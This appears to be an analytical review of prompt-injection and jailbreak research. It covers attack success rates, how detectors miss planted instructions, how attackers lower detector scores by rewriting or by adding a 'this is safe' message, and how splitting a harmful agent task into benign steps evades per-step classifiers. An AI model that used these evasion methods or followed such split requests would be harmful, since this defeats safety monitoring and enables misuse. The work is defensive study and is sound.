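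OpenAI published separate success rates for direct and indirect attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August 2026 update put the success rate of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.05 percent. Indirect attacks succeeded an average of 3.77 percent of the time against Sol and somewhat less often against two other versions, Terra and Luna. These rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chances of a real system being breached.

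*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a safety report on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in which an attacker that adapted to the model had 150 attempts per scenario. The model resisted every attempt in 60 percent of the scenarios.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
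| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tool use, adaptive attacker | 150 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | rate per attempt | 3.77% |

The table doesn't rank the companies, because their tests differ in the kind of attacker as well as the attempt budget. Damianakis and Psounis note that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition when they use its benchmark. A low rate there shows that a model resists attacks that worked on older models, which is easier than resisting an attacker who studies the new model and changes approach after each failure.

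### One technique can be enough

The competition's attacks often combined several strategies, so its results don't prove that simple attacks work. The researchers used language models to sort the participants' methods into 27 strategies, and then to tag every attempt with the strategies it used. The average attempt had four tags. Attempts tagged with the most successful strategy worked 4.3 percent of the time, but many of them also used other strategies, so we can't tell from this figure how often that strategy would work alone.

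Google's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash isolates a single technique better. An attacker that could only imitate the structure of a conversation succeeded in 64 percent of the scenarios, compared with 40 percent for one that could choose its techniques freely. Both had 150 attempts. The restricted attacker probably did better because it spent all its attempts on variations of a technique that worked. Damianakis and Psounis also found, using their own automated attacker, that short injections built on one or two constructions could succeed after repeated attempts.

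Attacks that rely on one method can be easier to filter if attackers reuse the wording. One participant in the competition wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Once a security team has seen that template, a single rule could catch most of its copies, so the filter needs only one reliable signal. Filtering is harder the first time an attacker uses a template and each time somebody rewrites it.

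### Attacks that detectors score as safe

Testing whether an attack can work without any known signal requires running the same texts through both a detector and a model. *Confidently Wrong* did this with three widely available detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. All three are classifiers trained on labelled examples to give each text a score between 0 and 1.

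The study set one threshold for each detector using a standard collection of prompts that users type directly, choosing the score that flagged 1 percent of the harmless prompts. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one. The study then tested the detectors at these same thresholds on five sets of texts, including the original collection. Four of the sets contained attacks.

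| Share of attacks missed | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (original collection) | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hijacking instructions planted in documents | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |

The hijacking instructions change what the assistant does with its output, for example by making it answer in another language, without adding harmful content. All three detectors caught nearly all the jailbreaks but missed most of the hijacking instructions. The fifth set contained only harmless prompts with words typical of attacks, and the detectors flagged 13 to 46 percent of them.

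The study also measured confidence on missed attacks, which is the average of one minus the score over the attacks a detector let through. A value near 1 means the detector scored them as almost certainly safe. The value was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure.

Much of this result follows from the low thresholds. A missed attack by definition scores below the threshold, so the measure could not have been lower than 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard. The study acknowledges this and adds a better check. The missed attacks scored only about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, so they were not just below the thresholds. The detectors scored them like ordinary text, since 99 percent of the harmless prompts in the original collection also fell below these thresholds. An operator who sends borderline inputs to a human reviewer would therefore catch few of the missed attacks.

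A different threshold would not solve the problem for these detectors. When the study reset the thresholds using the harmless documents, again allowing 1 percent false alarms, the detectors missed between 68 and 100 percent of the planted attacks. At its earlier threshold, the larger Prompt Guard had missed only 22 percent of the scams and misinformation, but it had also flagged about 15 percent of the harmless documents. ProtectAI-v2 had flagged 40 percent of the harmless documents, and it scored a planted attack lower than a harmless document more than half the time.

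A fourth detector, the general language model Qwen2.5-7B, failed for a different reason. Its task was to judge whether each text contained an injection. With its threshold fixed in the same way, it missed 81 percent of the hijacking instructions. But it scored a random hijacked document higher than a random harmless one 91 percent of the time, so the signal was present, and a better threshold could have caught many more attacks.

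### Did the missed attacks work?

A detector does little harm if the attacks it misses rarely work. To test whether the planted injections worked, the study asked two small models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, to summarise the documents containing them. The models had no other defence. The injections worked 41 percent of the time on the larger model and 43 percent on the smaller.

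The two larger detectors were no better at catching attacks that worked than attacks that failed. Of the injections they missed, 38 to 44 percent succeeded, compared with 37 to 46 percent of those they caught. They let through 53 to 68 percent of successful attacks, and the smallest detector let through about 97 percent. This is the most direct evidence here that an attack can succeed while a filter detects almost nothing wrong with it.

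The study is weaker evidence about danger. Its targets were small models from an earlier generation, and newer ones may resist many of the same injections. The most successful type of injection worked every time and made the model replace words with emoji. The study calls this type the most dangerous because of its success rate, but in most applications an answer full of emoji is only a nuisance. Its "severity" measure reflects confidence on missed attacks and contains no information about harm. These attacks do show that a planted instruction can take control of an output without raising the score. The study didn't test whether an attacker could use the same weakness to move money.

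### Suspicious words and planted instructions

A further experiment examined why detectors miss these attacks. It compared instructions with harmful and harmless wording, presenting each kind both alone and inside a document. An ideal detector of indirect injection would react to any instruction in a document that should contain only information, however the instruction is worded.

The larger Prompt Guard gave none of the instructions a high score, but its scores depended much more on whether the wording was harmful than on whether the instruction appeared alone or inside a document. Harmfully worded instructions scored 0.105 alone and 0.072 inside a document, while harmlessly worded ones scored 0.001 and 0.005.

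ProtectAI-v2, by contrast, gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone, more than twice the score of harmful ones. Inside a document, the same harmless wording scored 0.070. The study concludes that detectors respond to harmful content and not to the structure of an injection, which fits Prompt Guard better than ProtectAI-v2. None of the three detectors gave a high score to harmlessly worded instructions placed in a document, although that placement is what makes them indirect injections.

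The normal text around the instructions, rather than the added length, explained the drop in ProtectAI-v2's score. The experiment surrounded the instructions with up to 600 characters of either a normal document or meaningless filler. At 600 characters, the classifier scored the instructions at 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the filler. Harmless words similarly lower a spam filter's score when the filter gives them negative weights.

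Whether an attack shows "few signals" depends on the detector as well as the text. One test added a message to attacks, telling the detector that the input was safe. This lowered the score of the language model that served as a judge, which missed 31 attacks it had previously caught and caught 10 it had previously missed. The same message raised the scores of two classifiers, which treated it as another sign of attack. The larger Prompt Guard caught 108 additional attacks and ProtectAI-v2 caught 104, and neither missed any that it had caught before.

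### How an average can hide the misses

An operator might try to find such problems by checking whether a detector's scores are accurate as probabilities. The usual measure is calibration error, which compares the average score in each group of similarly scored texts with the actual share of attacks in that group. If 20 percent of the texts that score about 0.2 are attacks, that group has no error.

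The larger Prompt Guard had a low calibration error of 0.062 over all texts in the set of documents with planted scams and misinformation, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. This means it gave the attacks an average score of only about 0.09, when a perfect detector would have given them 1.

The two figures can differ so much because the set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every text a score of 0 would miss all 60 attacks, but its calibration error would be just 60 / 838, or 0.072. Prompt Guard's error of 0.062 is only slightly lower.

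Overall calibration error reflects missed attacks less as attacks become rarer. If a detector confidently misses m attacks in a set of N texts, those misses can add at most m / N to the error. Prompt Guard missed 13 of these attacks, which can add at most 13 / 838, or about 0.016. With 100 times as many harmless documents, the limit would be below 0.0002, though the detector would still miss the same 13 attacks. Real traffic usually contains a far smaller share of attacks than a test set does, so the problem is worse there.

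But a detector can have a high error on the attacks alone and still catch most of them. In this test, Prompt Guard caught 47 of the 60 attacks because its threshold was only 0.004. Its scores were poor as probabilities but still useful for ranking texts. An operator needs the miss rate at the chosen threshold as well as either calibration figure.

### What this means for summed scores

The rates in *Confidently Wrong* are for three classifiers and one judge, not for filters that add up matched phrases. Those filters miss different attacks and may do better or worse on the same documents. But if all the weights are positive, an attack that matches no rule gets the lowest possible score, as does every harmless text that matches no rule. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag all of those texts.

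A trained classifier can give two such texts slightly different scores, as the language model judge did when it ranked most hijacked documents above harmless ones. Adding up the signals gives both texts a score of zero, so the total can't distinguish them. The designer has to add a new signal before any rule for combining signals can help.

Combining the scores of several classifiers doesn't necessarily help either. In the experiment on wording, harmlessly worded instructions inside documents averaged 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on the three detectors. The sum of these averages is 0.078, their noisy-OR is 0.077 and their maximum is 0.070, so all three rules would let such a text pass at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7.

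Using raw scores may nonetheless discard some evidence. Only 1 percent of the harmless direct prompts reached the larger Prompt Guard's threshold, which is just below 0.005, so even a score that low can be evidence of an attack. If several independent detectors each gave a score unusually high for harmless text, Fisher's method could combine these faint signals into an alarm. To use it here, the designer would have to measure how often harmless documents, and not just harmless prompts, get such scores. About 15 percent of the harmless documents reached that Prompt Guard threshold, so the same score is much weaker evidence in a document.

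### Removing signals can weaken an attack

*Confidently Wrong* also tested what happens when an attacker removes the features that detectors react to. A program rewrote 91 injections and kept the versions that each detector scored lowest. The larger Prompt Guard missed 99 percent of the rewritten injections, up from 59 percent of the originals, and ProtectAI-v2 missed 87 percent, up from 65.

The rewriting also made the injections less effective. Before it, 38.5 percent worked on the smaller Qwen model. Afterwards, 15.4 percent of the versions selected against Prompt Guard worked, as did 19.8 percent of those selected against ProtectAI-v2. The share that both escaped the detector and worked was 15.4 percent for Prompt Guard and 16.5 percent for ProtectAI-v2.

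According to the study, this means a simple program can turn about one injection in six into a working attack that the detector passes. But in the study's earlier results, 23 percent of the planted injections escaped Prompt Guard and worked on the same model without any rewriting, and 29 percent did so with ProtectAI-v2. The two samples were not identical, but they covered the same seven types of attack in equal proportions. On average, then, an attacker would probably have done better by sending the original texts.

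Rewriting can still help attackers, who could rewrite only the injections that a detector catches, or keep trying until a version both escapes and works. The program made four attempts at each text and chose among them by the detector's score, without checking whether the model would still follow the injection. But the rewritten injections were less effective, which suggests that some of the features detectors react to also help an injection work. A filter that looks for those features can force attackers to choose between an attack that is easy to spot and one that often fails.

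### Looking inside the model

A filter can look for signals in the model's response to the text instead of in the wording. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods that read a model's internal state, using two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran 2,000 injections on each model and separated the ones it obeyed (800 for Qwen and 569 for Gemma) from the ones it did not. For each method, they calculated how often an attack scored above a harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

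Two of the methods were better at recognising failed attacks than successful ones, on both models. PIShield, which learns the difference between clean and injected prompts, scored 0.898 on failed attacks against Qwen and 0.637 on successful ones. The other method, which reads concepts out of the model's internal state, scored 0.519, close to guessing, on successful attacks against Gemma.

The other three methods did better on successful attacks than on failed ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, scored 0.949 on Qwen for successful attacks and 0.691 for failed ones. An injection that controls the answer has to influence the model, even if its wording looks harmless, and this method measures something close to that influence.

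The result depends on the operator having access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have. Gupta and Tembey also put every attack into a format that clearly separated the user's task from the outside content, but real agents often work with messier inputs.

Which detector scores higher also depends on which attacks are in the test. Over all attacks on Gemma, PIShield scored 0.935 and Attention Tracker 0.707, so an operator who compared only those figures would choose PIShield. On the attacks that worked, Attention Tracker scored higher, at 0.887 to 0.821.

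## Does each added technique make an attack more dangerous?

Attackers often use several techniques in one text, and the average attempt in the public competition used four. A filter that recognises every technique and gives each a similar weight would score such a text about four times as high as a text with one technique. That ranking reflects danger only if each technique adds to the attack's likely harm.

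An added technique can change how strongly the text suggests an attack and how likely the attack is to work, but the severity stays the same because the attacker is still asking for the same thing. Few harmless emails contain both encoded text and a false claim of authority, so finding both may be strong evidence of an attack even if the combination rarely works.

### Measuring whether two techniques add up

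Suppose researchers measure the attack success rate of one request in four versions: with neither technique, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. The interaction between the techniques is

interaction = success(both) − success(first) − success(second) + success(neither)

If the interaction is zero, the second technique raises the success rate by the same amount whether or not the first is present, so adding their effects is correct. If the interaction is positive, the two techniques together raise the success rate by more than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is negative, by less. In the invented examples below, the request succeeds 5 percent of the time with neither technique.

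| Invented case | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques add up | 20% | 25% | 40% | 0 |
| Redundant | 20% | 25% | 25% | −15 |
| Work only together | 5% | 5% | 45% | +40 |
| Interfere | 20% | 25% | 8% | −32 |

A filter that gives each technique a weight of 0.3 scores the combined text 0.6 in every row, although the combined attack's success rate ranges from 8 to 45 percent. Two techniques can be redundant because they exploit the same weakness in the model, or they can interfere because one garbles the wording that the other depends on. In the last row, removing either technique would lower the filter's score and make the attack more successful.

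Whether two techniques seem to reinforce each other can also depend on the scale used to measure success. Suppose an attack works 1 percent of the time with neither technique, 5 percent with either one alone and 20 percent with both. In percentage points, the interaction is 20 − 5 − 5 + 1 = +11. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the interaction is slightly negative, at −0.09. This is because either technique alone multiplies the odds of success by about 5.2, and multiplying by 5.2 twice would give a success rate of 21.5 percent, slightly more than the actual 20.

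The signs can also be reversed when attacks already succeed often. If an attack succeeds 50 percent of the time with neither technique, 80 percent with either one alone and 95 percent with both, the interaction is −15 percentage points but +0.17 in log-odds. Adding each technique's separate gain in percentage points would predict an impossible success rate of 110 percent. Adding log-odds avoids such predictions, which makes them useful for studying how techniques work. But expected harm rises in proportion to the probability of success, so percentage points are the better scale for judging danger.

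### How often attackers combine techniques

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) introduced PIAtlas, which groups 34 prompt injection techniques into six classes by how attackers construct the text. Each class corresponds to a part of the text that an attacker can change while making the same request: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the answer.

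The researchers collected 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets. A language model labelled 8,663 of them and quoted the words behind each label. One of the researchers labelled 300 texts without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels agreed closely. Their F1 score, which measures overlap and is 1 for identical labels, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques.

Among the 4,663 templates from benchmarks, the median used two classes and three techniques. About 38 percent used only one class, and none used more than five. But every injection contains an instruction, so 99.2 percent of the templates belong to the first class almost by definition, and a template with two classes usually adds just one other mechanism. One benchmark supplied 2,000 of the templates, reusing the same 400 tool names.

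The other 4,000 labelled texts came from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant that had working defences. These texts fell into about 3.3 classes each on average, compared with 1.9 in the benchmarks. Obfuscation, which makes a text harder for defences to read, appeared in 69 percent of the competition texts and 5 percent of the benchmark templates. Attackers may therefore add some techniques to get past a filter, even if those techniques do nothing to persuade the model.

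These figures show what attackers tried, and only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions to this competition and a similar one achieved their goal. Damianakis and Psounis do not report success rates by number of techniques, and they warn against judging how dangerous a class is by how common it is. They also classified thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. None needed more than three classes, and in many the decisive trick was how the text reached the model or appeared on screen.

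### What happened when students chose their own combinations

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) reports success rates for techniques used alone and together. At Sapienza University of Rome, 48 participants from a master's course each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They worked mostly in Italian on nine kinds of task, from eliciting biased statements to extracting a hidden word. The researchers labelled the techniques used in all 1,364 dialogues and found that the attack succeeded in 185.

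| Techniques in the dialogue | Successes | Dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 110 | 6% |
| Gradual escalation over several turns, alone | 12 | 36 | 33% |
| Short trigger phrases, alone | 12 | 41 | 29% |
| Most effective pair | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| A well-known prompt that combines techniques | 7 | 22 | 32% |
| All dialogues | 185 | 1,364 | 14% |

The best pair did no better than the best single techniques, but the samples are too small to rank them. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 15 to 52 percent for the pair and about 20 to 50 percent for gradual escalation.

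The "most effective pair" was prefix injection and objective juxtaposition, which both give the model conflicting goals. Prefix injection succeeded 19 times in dialogues that combined it with other techniques, a rate of 31.1 percent, which implies about 61 dialogues. The 20 that also used objective juxtaposition had 6 successes, or 30 percent, while the remaining 41 or so had 13, or about 32 percent. Adding objective juxtaposition to prefix injection therefore made no visible difference.

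Giarrusso and colleagues' totals allow only a rough comparison of single techniques with combinations, because they don't report an overall success rate for each. They sort techniques into eight categories, made up of seven families plus automatically generated triggers. Dialogues that used at least one technique succeeded 14 percent of the time, and those that used none succeeded 6 percent of the time. But successful dialogues used an average of 1.8 categories, while failed ones used 1.9. A first technique may have helped, but there is no sign that further categories did. This comparison misses combinations of techniques from the same category.

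The participants chose their own combinations, so these differences can't be attributed to the techniques alone. People may have added techniques when a task was hard or an earlier attempt had failed, which would make combinations look less effective than they are. Skilled attackers may also have preferred certain combinations, which would make those look more effective. The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and attacks on one of them succeeded 48 percent of the time.

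### Controlled tests of pairs

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. A language model rewrote 520 harmful requests using each of 12 techniques, and then using each of the 132 ordered pairs of different techniques. The researchers sent the rewritten requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. They chose these models, which are several generations old, partly because newer safeguards might have blocked the weaker techniques altogether.

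Depending on the model, only 5 to 14 percent of all technique pairs succeeded more often than either technique alone, and no pair did so on all three models. About half of the pairs could not be compared this way because too few of their texts still showed both techniques. Among the pairs that could be compared, the share was about twice as high.

It is easier for a pair of techniques to beat the better of the two than to match the sum of their effects. For example, if the plain request never works and two techniques succeed 20 and 25 percent of the time alone and 30 percent together, the pair beats the better technique but falls 15 points short of the sum, an interaction of −15 points. As long as neither technique makes the plain request less successful, any pair that fails to beat the better technique also falls short of the sum. Adding the two effects would therefore have overestimated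 the success rate for most of the pairs the researchers could compare.

Some techniques seem to have interfered with each other when combined. One group of pairs added a command to override earlier instructions to techniques that disguised or reworded the request. On average, both techniques remained recognisable in 338 of the 520 texts, so a filter could have counted two signals in each of those. Yet the texts succeeded only 0.76 percent of the time, compared with an average of about 5 percent across the three models when the same disguises and rewordings were used alone. The override command may have drawn attention to requests that would otherwise have had some chance of success.

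Fictional framing was by far the strongest single technique, succeeding 47 to 70 percent of the time. A weaker technique followed by fictional framing succeeded more often than the weaker technique alone, but generally less often than fictional framing alone. The comparison is imperfect because Bugnot and colleagues measured pairs only on texts where both techniques had survived, but single techniques on all 520 texts.

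A technique's effect can also depend on the setting. *AJAR* (2026) found that giving a model access to tools changed which harmful requests succeeded, rather than making all of them more likely to. Tools sometimes created new weaknesses and sometimes disrupted the conversation that a jailbreak relied on. Adding a fixed number of points for tool access would therefore overstate the risk of some attacks and understate the risk of others.

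A clean test would hold the model, the request and the attacker's effort constant while adding techniques one at a time, from none to three or more. None of these studies does this. Bugnot and colleagues test no more than two techniques together, and the automated attacker AUTOPI uses one narrowly defined technique at a time, with combinations left for future work.

A benchmark of 41 scenarios allows a looser comparison, between AUTOPI and another automated attacker, PIMiner. AUTOPI succeeded in 14 scenarios, and its successful injections combined fewer than two constructions on average. PIMiner succeeded in 16, with injections that combined about five. PIMiner had learned its strategies on 20 of these scenarios, and on the other 21 AUTOPI succeeded in 10 and PIMiner in 9. However, Damianakis and Psounis gave both attackers the same amount of computing, which allowed AUTOPI 529 attempts per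 scenario and PIMiner only 65. PIMiner's more elaborate injections may well have been more effective per attempt.

### Several techniques in separate texts

An attacker can also try techniques one after another without combining them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an automated attacker with three framings: role play, logical argument and appeals to authority. After three rounds of refinement against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the framings succeeded on 53, 55 and 69 percent of the harmful requests. At least one of the three succeeded on 88 percent, because they did not all work on the same requests. A filter that scores each text separately would never find all three framings in one text.

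Some of that gain comes from making three times as many attempts. When each framing got one round, at least one succeeded on 48 percent of the requests, less than any single framing achieved in three rounds. So for the same number of rounds, refining one framing worked better on this model than trying all three.

### A harmful aim in harmless parts

An attacker who splits a harmful aim across several turns, documents or requests doesn't need any suspicious technique. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines such an attack as one in which a user with a harmful aim h sends requests q₁ to qₖ that together accomplish h, although no single request does.

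In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers split a cyberattack into subtasks for the coding agent Claude Code. To measure the problem, they wrote 253 harmful tasks for agents in a test environment, such as falsifying audit records or stealing data. A language model split each task into three to nine steps, averaging six.

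Three safety classifiers judged each step without seeing the other steps and rated about 97 percent of them benign. Each classifier agreed with human labels on at least 94 percent of a 150-step sample. If the flagged steps were distributed at random, only about 17 percent of six-step attacks would contain at least one.

The researchers gave each task to seven agents, both whole and split into steps. After every step, they kept the changes the agent had made to files and databases but cleared the conversation, to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, behaved similarly. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused far fewer tasks to begin with.

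| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, six agents | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Attack success rate, six agents | at most 2.8% | 43–68% |
| Refusal rate, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Attack success rate, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

Splitting a task also makes it easier to carry out, so avoiding refusals may not explain the whole increase. A small model that had lost its ability to refuse accepted every unsplit task but completed none. Most failed split attacks failed because the agent made mistakes, while refusals caused 3 to 32 percent of the failures, depending on the agent. The success rate did not consistently rise or fall with the number of steps, so counting steps would not have identified the most successful attacks.

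### Why changing the weights does not help

If the parts of an attack each score zero, their total is zero, the same as for a single text that matches no rule. In practice the parts may score slightly above zero, but so do ordinary requests. Six parts that score 0.05 each add up to 0.30, as do six harmless requests with the same score. A harmless conversation with twenty such requests reaches 1.0.

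A designer might still hope to find scores for the parts that make the total work. An invented example shows that such scores may not exist. An accountant's assistant handles files for two clients, A and B. One request opens A's file or B's file, and the next sends the open file to A or to B. Sending clients their own files is routine, but sending a file to the other client is a leak. Let a and b be the scores for opening A's and B's files, and x and y the scores for sending a file to A and to B. To block both leaks and allow both routine cases, the filter needs

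a + y ≥ threshold and b + x ≥ threshold (leaks)

a + x < threshold and b + y < threshold (routine)

Added together, the two leak conditions require a + b + x + y to be at least twice the threshold, but the two routine conditions require the same total to be less than that, so no scores can satisfy all four conditions.

Taking the maximum or using noisy-OR also fails. Sending the open file to B has to score higher than sending it to A if the file is A's, and lower if it is B's. Fixed scores for the parts cannot produce both results under any rule in which a higher score for a part never lowers the total. The filter needs a new signal for whether the recipient owns the file, which it can compute only from both requests together.

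Pramod and colleagues measured how much the earlier conversation helps a language model monitor detect attacks from an agent's actions. They tested the monitor on 582 split attacks and 583 harmless conversations, allowing false alarms on at most 10 percent of the harmless ones. It caught 78 percent of the attacks when given only the agent's latest message, and 94 percent when also given the conversation up to that point.

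The first figure is high partly because the monitor reads the agent's actions. In many of the attacks, the agent eventually takes a step that is harmful by itself, such as drafting a fraudulent email, even though the user's requests look innocent. An input filter that reads only those requests has less evidence of an attack. The test also used one model to write all the agent's messages and simulate its tools, and it did not measure how well the monitors would withstand attackers who try to evade them. Even a filter that remembers earlier requests may miss the attacker's goal if the attacker spreads the requests across several accounts or models, as Kothamasu and colleagues point out.

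## What does counting catch, and how many false alarms does it cause?

A filter that stores a conversation's history can count signals across messages as well as within each one. The strongest argument for counting is that persistence can be evidence of an attack, and no single message can show it. Many people write something that looks like an attack at some point, perhaps in a story or in a question about how chatbots work, but few do so in message after message.

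Suppose a pattern appears in 10 percent of the messages that attackers send and 2 percent of the messages that other users send, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 5. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a single match raises the probability of attack to only 0.5 percent. If all four messages in a conversation match and the messages are independent, the combined ratio is 625 and the probability rises to 38 percent. But messages in a real conversation depend on each other. A user writing a role-play story may match the same pattern every time, so four matches are weaker evidence than a ratio of 625.

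### Why an average does not rise

An obvious way to score a conversation is to average the scores of its messages. *Peak + Accumulation* examines a version that gives later messages more weight, with the weights rising evenly from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last:

conversation score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If every message in a conversation has the same score, the weighted average equals that score, however long the conversation is. Four messages that score 0.5 average 0.5, and so do 20. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter can't block a conversation unless at least one message scores 0.7 or higher. In a trial on nine handwritten attacks, five matched a pattern in every user message but scored only 0.3 to 0.5.

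The paper also wrongly says that such an attack scores the same as one suspicious message in an otherwise clean conversation. If three harmless messages come before one that scores 0.5, the weighted average is 0.17. A lower threshold could therefore separate persistent attacks from isolated matches. But an average can't exceed the highest message score, and it can't treat 20 suspicious messages as worse than two.

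### Adding persistence to the peak

The paper's alternative starts from the highest message score and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × m + 0.15 × (c − 1) + bonuses

Here m is the share of messages that match at least one pattern, and c is the number of pattern categories with a match anywhere in the conversation. One bonus adds 0.2 when the scores keep rising over at least three messages. Another adds 0.7 when a user keeps sending nearly the same message. The score cannot exceed 1, and the filter blocks conversations that reach 0.7.

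| Message scores | Peak | Share matching | Categories | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 25% | 1 | 0.41 | allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.875 | block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 0.95 | block |

The conversation in the last row scores 0.95 instead of the average's 0.5, so the filter now catches it.

But the formula uses the share of matching messages, not their number. Two matches in two messages also score 0.95, as do 20 in 20, so the complaint about the average applies here too. Harmless messages also lower the score. Four messages that score 0.5, among six harmless ones, give 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.68. The filter allows this conversation, even though it has as many suspicious messages as the one it blocked at 0.95.

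### How strong the evidence is

In a test on 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8 percent recall) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (a 1.20 percent false-positive rate). It runs in microseconds and needs no language model.

The recall figure is weak evidence about real attacks. Nine of the attacks were handwritten, and a program assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts. The sentences came from four of the filter's own pattern categories, so these attacks were almost guaranteed to contain what the filter looks for. The test mainly measures how well the formula combines matches once the patterns have found them.

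Recall was zero on two other collections of attacks, whose wording is innocuous. The paper leaves them out of its results because no pattern-matching filter could be expected to detect them. That describes the method's limits fairly, but leaving them out means the 90.8 percent applies only to attacks that use recognisable phrases.

The labels also favour the formula. Sixty of the conversations labelled harmless each contained one injection among three or four ordinary messages. The filter allowed all of them, which the paper counts as a success. This assumes that a single injection is not an attack, but one planted passage was enough to beat every model in the public competition. If those 60 conversations counted as attacks, recall would fall to 534 out of 648, or 82.4 percent.

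The paper reports that the developer tuned the formula on conversations separate from the test set. However, its chart of the tuning results shows the same totals as the test results, 588 and 10,066, and the same recall and false-positive rate at the chosen setting. If the developer tuned and tested on the same conversations, the formula would probably do worse on new ones.

When the factor that multiplies m rose from 0.375 to 0.4 during tuning, recall jumped from 77.4 to 89.8 percent, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11 to 1.19 percent. The paper calls this a phase transition, but also explains that it follows from the arithmetic of the score. Two pattern categories have a weight of 0.3, and a conversation that matches one of them in every message scores 0.3 plus the factor. At a factor of 0.4, all such conversations reach the threshold of 0.7 together. With a threshold of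 0.65, the jump would have come at a factor of 0.35. The jump shows that the test contained many attacks built in the same way, but it is not evidence of how real attackers behave.

The false-positive rate is more credible, because 10,000 of the harmless conversations came from real ChatGPT users. All 121 false alarms were among these conversations. The false alarms included role-play, discussions of what AI systems can do, and fiction with authority figures. The sample left out every conversation with a message marked as toxic, so the rate in unfiltered traffic may be higher.

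### Other ways to use the history

A plain sum over messages has the opposite problem from an average: it grows with every message, which is why twenty harmless requests that scored 0.05 each reached 1.0 in the earlier example. A method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, corrects this by subtracting the level that is normal for harmless messages:

new total = max(0, old total + message score − normal level)

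With a normal level of 0.05, the twenty harmless requests leave the total at zero. The total can't fall below zero, so a user can't offset later risky messages by starting with many unusually innocent ones. *SafeDream* (2026) applies this rule to the log-odds of each message's risk score and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

CUSUM only works if the messages in an attack score higher on average than harmless ones. They may not if the attacker splits up a request. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found in *Breaking the Assumptions* that a CUSUM monitor flagged 12.11 percent of successful jailbreaks and 15.1 percent of the conversations that did not end in one.

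A filter can also judge every new message together with the user's earlier ones. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared this with judging each message alone. In both cases, the detector flagged a conversation if it flagged any message in it.

| What the detector read | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 6.34% | 51.22% |
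| Each message with the user's earlier ones | 4.23% | 21.95% |

The percentages imply a small test, with 142 attacks and 82 harmless conversations. But both error rates fell, which changing the threshold alone can't achieve, so the detector gained information from the history.

The false-positive rates are high partly because a single flagged message flags the whole conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it flags 18 percent of harmless conversations that are 20 messages long. An operator who knows only the per-message rate will underestimate how many users the filter interrupts.

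The same trade-off appears when several detectors monitor one conversation. *Conf-Guard* (2026) describes two alternatives to adding their scores with equal weight. The system can end the conversation as soon as any detector would end it, but then every detector's false alarms reach the user. Or it can wait until all of them would end it, in which case an attack gets through if just one detector misses it.

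Counting can do well in tests of such methods for the wrong reason. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that in CoSafe, a widely used collection, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one. A filter that only counted messages would get a perfect result.

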